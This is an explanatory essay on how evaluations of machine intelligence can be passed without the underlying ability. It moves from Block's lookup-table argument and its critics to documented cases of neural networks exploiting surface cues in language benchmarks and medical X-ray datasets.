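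3. A simple machine could use this list to answer anything. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the questioner's second remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it carries on in this way until the hour is up.
4. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

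Block concluded that a capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that it also matters how a system produces them. He called this view psychologism.

Readers tend to resist the fourth step, because if the machine's wit belongs to its programmers, the same might seem true of any programmed machine. Block replied that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own. He compared his own machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability.

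Like Block's machine, the Mechanical Turk relied on someone else's intelligence, but its operator thought about each position as it arose. Block's programmers do all their thinking before the questioner types a word, so a search of the machine would find a very long tape and no hidden operator.

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) reports that John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had mentioned the idea in 1956. McDermott points out that the machine would also have to store pauses, since a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The test also needs a fixed time limit, and the judges must not compare notes, or they might notice that one table was behind all the conversations. Comparing transcripts exposed Eugene's stock phrases in much the same way.

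Block's machine is competent without being intelligent, because it would have a sensible reply to everything in conversations of up to an hour. Nobody can fake competence across the whole range, because a system that gives right results across that range is competent. Evaluators are more at risk from a smaller machine that stores replies only to the questions they are likely to ask.

### Searle's different target

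A year before Block's paper, the philosopher John Searle published *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which contains a thought experiment that people often confuse with Block's. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written instructions for handling Chinese characters. His replies seem to the people outside to come from a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle used the example to attack the claim that a machine that answers questions about a story can "literally be said to understand the story".

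Searle's objection applies to every computer program, however it works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* summarises one of Searle's premises as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics" (rules for handling symbols do not supply their meaning). Better test results would not answer his objection, because he grants the machine perfect answers from the start. Block objected only to the crude way his machine finds its answers, and he thought that some other symbol-handling systems would be intelligent. His argument matters more to an evaluator, who can at least try to find out whether a system is looking up its answers.

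### How big the table would be

Suppose that at each point in a conversation there are ten sensible choices for the next word. That gives 100 different conversations of two words, 1,000 of three words and 10^100 of a hundred words. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a machine that stored one conversation on each atom could cover only conversations of up to about 80 words. To cover a hundred words, it would have to store 10^20 conversations on every atom. Increasing its storage a millionfold would add only six words to the length it could cover.

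Ten choices is a low estimate. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses a figure from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that works out at about five bits per word, or 32 equally likely choices.

Block also described a smaller design, in which the machine stores one reply to each remark instead of every sensible reply. Only the questioner's words then multiply the number of entries. If the questioner does half the talking, there are enough atoms for a conversation of 160 words instead of 80, which is still less than a minute of speech.

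Block himself raised the objection that the machine would be too large, using larger numbers. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block assumed that 10^15 of them make sense, a figure he admitted was arbitrary, and that an hour's test would take about 100 sentences. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He did not think this damaged his argument, which required only that the machine be logically possible.

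### Dennett's quick probe

In his 1985 chapter "Can Machines Think?", Dennett defended Turing's test as a practical instrument. He thought it was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" (quoted in Shieber), as long as the questioner could ask about anything. A short conversation of that kind tests a very large range of abilities, because the machine has to be ready for all of them even though the questioner samples only a few. Dennett assumed that nothing could pass such a test without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

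In *Turing Tests*, a message to an AI mailing list, Firschein (1986) drew attention to Dennett's comparison of the Turing test with a test for great cities. A visitor might check whether a place offers a symphony orchestra, a Rembrandt and professional sport on a randomly chosen day. A city that has all of these probably has much else. Dennett admitted that a small town could pass by hiring some musicians and athletes and renting a painting, but it would have little reason to do so.

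Builders of conversation programs do have a reason, as the entrants for the Loebner Prize showed. The comparison also overlooks that an open conversation is hard to rig because the programmer does not know what the judge will ask, whereas the small town can read the list of attractions before it starts hiring. When the Loebner committee restricted conversation to a single topic, it gave programmers some advance knowledge of the questions.

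### Shieber's proof by questioning

Dennett relied on intuition for his claim that a short probe is enough. Shieber, who had criticised the first Loebner contest, tried to calculate how short it could be. He used an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which one party questions another until only a tiny, measurable chance of error remains.

In the main example, Peter claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the points would turn one into the other. Victoria cannot check this because it would take too long. Instead, she secretly chooses one of the networks, shuffles its points and asks Peter which one she started from. If the networks are different, Peter can work out the answer every time (the proof puts no limit on his computing power). If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both and he can only guess. He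 then has a 50% chance of guessing correctly in one round, and about a one in a million chance of guessing correctly in all of twenty rounds.

Shieber treated the Turing test as only analogous to a mathematical proof of this kind. The first half of his argument concerns general capacity, which he defined, for illustration, as giving sensible replies to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a judge drew sequences at random, a machine without this capacity would reply sensibly to more than 75% of them in only about 1 in 500 tests of 100 sequences each, or about 1 in 10^27 tests of 1,000 sequences each. Random typing, which could in theory produce a perfect conversation by luck, would have no realistic chance of passing.

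The second half rules out the table. A machine that can handle half of all conversations of a certain length cannot be storing a reply for each, because half of an impossibly large table is still impossibly large. To find that length, Shieber needed a limit on storage. He allowed one bit for every cube of space 10^-35 metres across, roughly the smallest scale at which current physics makes sense, and multiplied by a generous estimate of the volume of the universe. He got 10^184 bits and rounded this up to 10^200. The table below applies his method to this figure and to the others he discusses, assuming five bits per word and 200 words per minute.

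| Storage limit for the universe | Bits | Test that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Shieber's rounded-up figure | 10^200 | About 140 words, or 40 seconds |
| Limit from the surface area of a region | 10^120 | About 80 words, or 24 seconds |
| Limit from the number of quantum states | 10^90 | About 60 words, or 18 seconds |
| A thousand orders of magnitude above the first | 10^1200 | About 800 words, or 4 minutes |

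So even an absurd overestimate of storage adds only a few minutes to the test. A machine that passes many random tests of at least a minute almost certainly has a general capacity for sensible replies, and it is not getting them from a complete table. To conclude that the machine is intelligent, Shieber also had to assume that anything with such a capacity and without such a table is intelligent. He claimed only to have answered Block, and accepted that another argument against the test might succeed.

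Shieber found that the Turing test shares the weaknesses of interactive proofs. Both convince only the person asking the questions. Anyone who reads the transcript of a Turing test has to trust that the judge did not agree the questions with the programmer beforehand, or stick to subjects the program was known to handle well. Shieber calls a test rigged in either way a "cooked demo". Running two tests at once can also invalidate both. He gives a six-line program that, like Block's chess trick, sends each judge's messages to the other, so that the two judges unknowingly talk to each other and both credit the machine.

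### A table and a pamphlet

Some of Searle's critics said that the man and his book together understood Chinese, even though the man alone did not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque asked what kind of book this could be. He replaced Chinese with a much simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers, and imagined a man in the room who does not know how to add.

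Levesque's Book A is a pure lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The man turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and eventually reaches a page with the total on it, without having added anything. But Book A needs 10^200 entries. Levesque assumed the universe had 10^100 atoms, far more than the usual estimate, and each atom would still have to hold 10^100 totals.

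Book B does the same job in a few pages, with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of every pair of digits and instructions for using it. The man works down the right-hand column one digit at a time, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries the rest to the next column. Levesque argues that a man who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard the word "addition".

He also considered books between these two extremes:

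| Book | What it stores | Entries | Is the man adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The total of every list of twenty numbers | 10^200 | No, but the book cannot exist |
| C | The sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, with instructions for combining them | 10^20 | Yes |
| D | The sum of every pair of two-digit numbers, with instructions | 10,000 | Yes |
| B | The sum of every pair of digits, with instructions | 100 | Yes |

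Book C shows that a lot of memorising does not by itself disqualify a method. Its table was about as large as anyone could build in 2009, but the man who uses it still breaks a long problem into parts and combines the results. Levesque looked for what he called "a general competence". Book B could handle any list of numbers of any length with another page or so of instructions, while nobody could extend Book A in this way.

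A partial table would not let the man cheat. If it held totals for 10^20 of the possible lists, the chance that it included a list drawn at random would be 1 in 10^180. Levesque concluded that nobody could get the totals right without some form of addition, and suspected that faking Chinese would be even harder.

His conclusion about addition is better supported than his step from addition to conversation. In what he calls the Summation Room, the only acceptable answer is one exact total of up to twelve digits, so a method that omits carrying will fail on almost every list. The number of possible questions may be far greater in conversation, but a bad method can succeed more often there because a reply like "Tell me more" is passable after a great many remarks.

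### Aaronson on what sceptics must claim

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson used the lookup table to argue against people who think that no computer could ever pass a strong version of Turing's test. One of them was the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer following fixed rules can reach. People usually decide that somebody is conscious after a short exchange, which Aaronson generously allowed to contain 10^20 bits. A table of one person's replies to every possible exchange of that length would be finite, so a program that gives those replies exists, at least in the mathematical sense, and passing is therefore not flatly impossible.

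A sceptic can argue that passing would take too much time or memory. Computer scientists distinguish requirements that grow as a power of a problem's size from those that grow exponentially. If a program takes n² steps for a conversation of n words, doubling the length quadruples the number of steps. If it takes 2^n steps, each extra word doubles the number. At 100 words, the first program needs 10,000 steps and the second more than 10^30. The memory for Block's table grows exponentially. Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have claimed that nothing much more efficient than the table is possible, which would mean that no computer in our universe could simulate a person.

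Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it. Mathematicians still haven't proved even the much better-defined conjecture that P differs from NP (roughly, that some puzzles have solutions that are easy to check but that no method can find quickly). Nobody has shown that every program that could pass needs exponential resources, as the table does.

Some of Searle's critics used the same difference in computing resources to argue that a compact program that passed the test would have to contain representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. They thought nothing else could explain how such a small program did so well. Aaronson found this argument "extremely interesting" but declined to say whether such a program would be conscious or intelligent.

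### Rules instead of stored answers

ELIZA was neither a giant table nor something like a mind, which Searle's critics had assumed were the only two possibilities. A single rule in its script could handle an unlimited number of sentences, and the rule took up no more space as the conversation got longer. So the storage calculation does not rule out a collection of thousands or millions of such rules.

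Block saw this possibility and suggested combining "a relatively small number of trees", meaning branching sets of stored replies, with tricks like Weizenbaum's. The machine would only have to do as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. The questioner could agree to use Basic English, which has 850 words. Block admitted that such measures only postpone the explosion in size. Even with two choices per word instead of ten, the number of conversations would pass 10^80 at 266 words. But he suspected they could postpone it long enough to get through a test.

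McDermott objects to treating this as part of the same argument. The table, unlike a bag of tricks, is guaranteed to succeed because it is complete. He thinks Block's paper led many people to believe that programmers can always find enough tricks to fake intelligence. He is right that the table does not show this, but its impossible size does not show that tricks must fail either. Evaluators have to test how well an incomplete set of rules can fake intelligence, and the hand-written rules of the Loebner programs did it badly.

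Shieber's sampling argument still applies here because it does not depend on how the machine works. If a rule-based system gives sensible replies to a large random sample of all possible remarks, it has the general capacity to reply sensibly. The sample would show that the rules work for far more remarks than the test included, though not whether they amount to thought.

### Questions the builder can foresee

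Human judges tend to type predictable things, such as greetings and questions about the weather. A builder who knows this can prepare for the most likely inputs and leave out nearly all the rest. The arguments of Dennett, Shieber and Levesque all require a less predictable examiner. Levesque's partial table fails on random lists of numbers, but if the examiner picked from the same thousand lists every time, a table of those thousand totals would get full marks.

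*The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the test to a school inspection. The pupils answer the inspector's questions very well, but the inspector then learns that the principal knew the topics in advance and that the school had taught nothing but 18th-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas for three years. The pupils have learned something, but the inspector cannot judge their general education. By the same reasoning, the post argues, if an AI built to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed a Turing test, that would be much more impressive than if an AI designed to pass had done so.

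Follow-up questions increase the number of replies a builder must prepare. A builder who expects 1,000 opening questions needs 1,000 replies. If every reply could lead to ten different follow-ups, the third round of follow-ups alone would need a million replies. Shieber also notes that an examiner who chooses each question based on the last answer could in theory expose a machine much faster than one who asks random questions. Several of Eugene's judges gave up this advantage by letting the program change the subject.

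### Possible in principle

None of these calculations refutes Block's argument, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. He even suggested that his machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible, because its tapes could then fit inside a human head. Shieber replied that the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter divides, but he agreed that Block was "right in principle" and that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence.

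McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argued in 2009 that Turing never needed such a guarantee. They said his test only had to work in the actual world, because he was not defining thinking. An evaluator's test also only has to work in the actual world, so the evaluator can ignore machines that would have to be larger than the universe.

One repair to the definition would be to require that an intelligent system give sensible replies without an exponential search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also thought the requirement was ambiguous. If the system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people might fail, since human thinking may only keep that growth within bounds for long enough to be useful. If keeping it within bounds is enough, a sufficiently efficient version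 of his machine might qualify.

Other critics dispute his fourth step, the verdict that the machine has no intelligence even though it answers everything. McDermott imagines a program that models a human mind and a procedure that automatically converts it into a table giving the same replies. No team of programmers has thought up the answers in advance, so no one else can be credited with their wit. If the original program was intelligent, he sees no reason to deny that the table is. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

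For machines that someone could actually build, the arguments show how much storage imitation requires. A fixed list of questions requires one stored answer per question. As the subjects widen and the follow-ups become harder to predict, the number of answers needed grows exponentially, and the builder has to rely on rules that also work for questions nobody wrote down. If the rules work everywhere, as Book B's do for addition, the machine has the competence. If they work only for some questions, the examiner has to find one where they fail, and no theorem gives the number of questions that will take.

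## Benchmarks passed by surface cues, 2016 to 2025

Programmers wrote the rules that ELIZA and Eugene Goostman followed, but a neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, learns its rules from examples. From about 2016, neural networks came close to human scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare systems. Researchers then found that many of these networks had learned shortcuts.

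### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

Developers train a network to name what is in a photograph by giving it thousands of photographs, each labelled with the right answer. The network guesses a label, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right label more likely. The procedure takes account only of how well the guesses match the labels, so the network can improve its guesses by using any feature that tends to appear with a label, even one unrelated to the thing the label names. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the example of a network that recognised monkeys accurately in their usual surroundings but could label a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In its training photographs, guitars tended to appear with people and not with monkeys.

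Developers normally test a network on examples kept out of training, often by shuffling one large set and holding part of it back. This catches a network that has only memorised its training photographs, because the test photographs are new to it. It does not catch the guitar rule, because guitars appear with people in the test photographs too. Exposing that rule requires showing the network a guitar without a person.

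### Distracting sentences

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is always a stretch of text from the paragraph. By mid-2017 the best system had scored 84.7 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, while people scored 91.2.

Jia and Liang suspected that reading comprehension systems were finding answers by matching words. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Their program wrote these sentences by changing key words in the question, picking a false answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement. For example, it turned a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution into "The NBC division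 of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid online workers then corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the true answer.

Given a paragraph and asked which quarterback was 38 when he played in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system correctly answered John Elway. When the paragraph also contained "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean.

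The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36. The 36 is a worst case, because for each question Jia and Liang used whichever of up to five added sentences did the most harm. With one added sentence chosen at random, the average fell to about 47. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence, so the sentences were not especially confusing in themselves.

Jia and Liang then trained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on the harder test rose from 35 to 70. But when they put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

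### Answering without the question

Researchers also tested language understanding by giving a system two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asking it whether the hypothesis must be true, might be true or cannot be true if the premise is true. To build SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, researchers gave crowd workers photo captions as premises and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type.

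In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task can't be done properly without the premise, so the classifier should have scored about 34%, the result of always choosing the most common label, but it scored 67%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

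This kind of check is called a partial-input baseline. The researcher withholds a necessary part of the question and tests whether a system still scores above chance.

The crowd workers had left patterns in their writing, which Gururangan and colleagues called annotation artefacts. Workers could quickly contradict a caption by denying something, so words like "nobody" and "never" were signs of a contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For hypotheses that had to be true, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog". For those that might be true, they often added a purpose or a cause. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors"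 and puppies running "to catch a stick".

To measure how much full systems benefited from such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test problems into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93% on the easy SNLI problems and 73% on the hard ones. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore overstated its ability, but it was not ignoring the premise, because a system that relied only on the classifier's cues would have done very badly on the hard problems.

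### HANS

McCoy and colleagues looked for shortcuts that use both sentences. They suspected that networks were answering "must be true" whenever the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 problems supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it.

They wrote 30 sentence templates and used them to generate 30,000 problems, half of which the rule would get wrong. They called the set HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI (natural language inference) Systems. It covers the general rule and two narrower versions of it. The table gives results for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which the researchers had trained on MultiNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

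| Rule: the hypothesis follows if ... | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| it is a complete clause or phrase within the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

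BERT had scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. If the HANS problems had just been too hard for it, it would have scored about 50% on them. It scored far below that on the problems where the rules give the wrong answer, which is strong evidence that it was following something like those rules. Three other systems had similar results.

Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI and got 76% right, but they did equally well whether or not the surface rules gave the right answer. Three linguists averaged 97%.

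The networks were capable of doing better. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new problems like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT then got nearly all of HANS right. In further trials they left some kinds of sentence out of the added problems. BERT handled several of these well, but it got none of the passive sentences right when the hypothesis did follow from the premise. The added problems still included many passive sentences whose hypotheses did not follow, and BERT had probably learned to answer that way for every passive.

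### The word "not"

The most complete collapse came on the test of arguments in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

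In 2019 BERT scored 77% on this test in its best run, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because the items require world knowledge that nobody had given the model. They looked for words that predicted the correct answer and defined two measures of how useful such a cue is. Both depend on the number of items in which the word appears in one warrant but not the other, because it can favour an answer only in those items.

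- **Coverage** is the share of all items in which the word appears in only one warrant.
- **Productivity** is the share of those items in which that warrant is the correct one.

Take an invented dataset of five items, with the word "not" as the cue.

| Argument | Correct warrant | Wrong warrant | Choosing the warrant with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella, because it is raining | Getting wet is not pleasant | Getting wet is pleasant | Right |
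| Take the train, because it is cheap | The train is not slow | The train is slow | Right |
| Buy the house, because it has a garden | The garden does not flood | The garden floods | Right |
| Skip the film, because it is long | Long films are dull | Long films are not dull | Wrong |
| Call a doctor, because the child has a fever | The fever is high | The fever is slight | Cannot choose |

The word "not" appears in only one of the two warrants in four of the five items, so the cue's coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. The warrant containing "not" is correct in three of those four, so the cue's productivity is 3/4, or 0.75. A system that ignored the arguments, chose the warrant with "not" in those four items, and guessed on the other would average 3.5 out of 5, or 70%.

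In the real dataset, "not" had a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61. By the same calculation, a model using only "not" would score about 57%. On the test items alone, the cue's productivity was only 0.52, barely better than guessing. BERT must have used other cues as well, and Niven and Kao found more, including "is", "do" and "will not". When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without claims or reasons, its best run still reached 71%.

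They then added a mirrored copy of every item, with the claim reversed so that the other warrant is correct. In the invented dataset, the first copy would be "Don't take an umbrella, because it is raining", and the correct warrant would be "Getting wet is pleasant". With all five copies added, "not" separates the warrants in eight of ten items and picks the correct one in four of those eight. Its coverage is still 0.8, but its productivity is 0.5, no better than chance. The same happens to every other cue in the warrants. After training on the original items, BERT scored 53% at best on the mirrored test and 50% on average.

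Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". The mirrored test supports this conclusion for BERT trained on this dataset. But the dataset had only 1,210 training items, and the test does not show what BERT could have learned from better data.

The task's creators had come close to the same discovery in 2017. When they added mirrored items to the training data, their networks did no better than guessing. Mirroring had removed the cues from the training data, while the ordinary version still contained them, but the creators took the result as a sign that nobody could solve the task just by looking at the words.

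### Winograd schemas

Levesque, who imagined the man adding numbers from a book, had tried to build this protection into a test from the start. In 2010 he proposed a challenge based on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Such a pair is called a Winograd schema. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in one version and too small in the other.

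As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, with a pronoun that refers to something different in each. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Any cue that does not involve the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so it is right only half the time. Levesque also ruled out pairs that simple word associations could solve. For example, a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" would be unsuitable, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

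Good Winograd schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences. Critics warned early that researchers would find a way to pass without solving the larger problem. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques". The computer scientist Ed Hovy expected a smart graduate student to find a way to pass it.

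Six systems entered the only Winograd Schema Challenge contest, held in 2016. It began with 60 pronoun problems, mostly from books and newspapers, and the best system got 58% right. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard collection of Winograd problems. By November another team had reached 90.1% with a language model trained on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by crowd workers.

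To examine how the models had managed this, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave a point only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. The score of a leading model fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. This drop is weaker evidence of reliance on surface cues than it looks, because a model that made random mistakes on 10% of the sentences would also get only about 80% of the pairs right.

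Their partial-input baselines are more telling. When they deleted the two things the pronoun could refer to, leaving text like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the model still chose correctly 61% of the time. With only the part of the sentence that contained the pronoun, it scored 65%. Guessing would give 50%, so the schemas contained cues despite their careful design. Earlier researchers had identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable by association. In one, the model must decide whether "it" in "get it repaired" means a fallen tree or the roof the tree crashed through.

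These cues do not account for the whole of a 90% score. Elazar and colleagues attributed most of the progress to training on WinoGrande. In a version of the test that needed no such training, the models they tried did no better than chance on pairs. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this analysis does not apply to later language models, which did well without special training. (Some of the schemas had also found their way into the text used to train language models, which is a different problem.)

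Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had both helped to create the challenge, co-wrote the 2022 reassessment. They judged that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. Its creators had assumed that a machine, like a person, would need common sense to work out what "it" means. They had decided not to ask for explanations, because they had no clear way to mark them.

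### Horses with a copyright mark

PASCAL VOC was a well-known competition in recognising objects in photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems that both did very well on its 2007 images. The paper used a method that works backwards from a system's answer to calculate how much each pixel contributed to it. The result is a heatmap in which the pixels that mattered most stand out.

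For photographs of horses, a neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. The other system's heatmaps, produced with an older technique, highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark naming their source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the organisers had collected the images automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Neither the organisers nor the entrants noticed the watermarks for years.

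By editing photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the older system relied on text in the horse pictures. When they cut this text out, the older system's confidence in its answer fell sharply, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older system switched from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of the others to make them square. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network partly relied on it. People had gone through heatmaps for all 20 types of object without noticing this, and it was discovered only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. The horse and aeroplane cases are well documented, unlike the story of the tank detector, which has no confirmed source.

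### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Shortcuts in medical systems could harm patients. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the others.

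Accuracy here means the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and a perfect network reaches 1. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The higher figure was misleading even for the two original hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because it could partly tell the patients apart by hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital, without using the X-ray, scored 0.861.

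Zech and colleagues showed that a separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Most regions of an image were also enough on their own to identify the hospital, so removing the tokens would not have solved the problem.

To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the shortcut, researchers selected new training sets with the same overall rate but different rates at each hospital.

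| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | Score on new images from both | Score on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the difference between the rates grew, the networks scored higher on data from the hospitals they were trained on and lower on data from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain in any other way.

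When COVID-19 arrived, researchers repeated the mistake in a more extreme form. Many took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected patients from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way. They used 408 images of infected patients, largely cropped from scientific publications, and took images of uninfected patients from the NIH collection. The networks did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their performance on images from hospitals in Valencia, Spain.

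Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the network's estimates moved towards the wrong answer for both. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on images from elsewhere, even though the infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish set came from the same region.

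*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of imaging models fit for clinical use. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### What each check can miss

A partial-input baseline is easy to run and needs no new data, but it finds only cues in the part of the input the researcher keeps. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier could not have found the word-matching rule in HANS, because that rule compares two sentences and the classifier saw only one. A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but researchers need a further test, such as Niven and Kao's mirrored items, to show that a particular system uses it.

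Minimally altered pairs give that kind of evidence. If a small change reverses the correct answer but the system's answer stays the same, the system has missed what matters. But someone has to think of the right change. Pfungst covered the horse's eyes because he already suspected that Hans was using sight. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a system can still get both halves of a pair right if each half has its own cue. Systems trained on altered examples may also just learn how the examples were altered, as Jia and Liang's did.

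Data from another source can expose a cue that nobody has thought of, but a drop in the score may have other causes, such as different labelling. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, while the other hospitals' labels were stricter. DeGrave and colleagues tested a similar explanation for their own drop by relabelling the Spanish images, and the drop remained. A good score is not conclusive either, because the new source may share the cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between infected and uninfected patients in both of their datasets. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, even though half of it remained on images from new hospitals.

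Heatmaps can reveal an unexpected cue from a single image, as they did with the horses. They show which pixels matter but not how the system uses them, and a person still has to notice that something is wrong, so both Lapuschkin's and DeGrave's teams also edited the images to see whether the answers changed. Heatmaps are also less useful when the cue is spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* instead trained networks to detect particular shortcuts. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between images of infected and uninfected patients in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. A detector of this kind can rule out only the shortcuts it was built to find.

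### Cues in newer benchmarks

Crowd workers' habits caused many of the problems in the language datasets, but text written by language models can have similar problems. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) examined sentence pairs for which three language models had written the hypotheses. Classifiers given only the hypothesis still did far better than chance. Those trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns.

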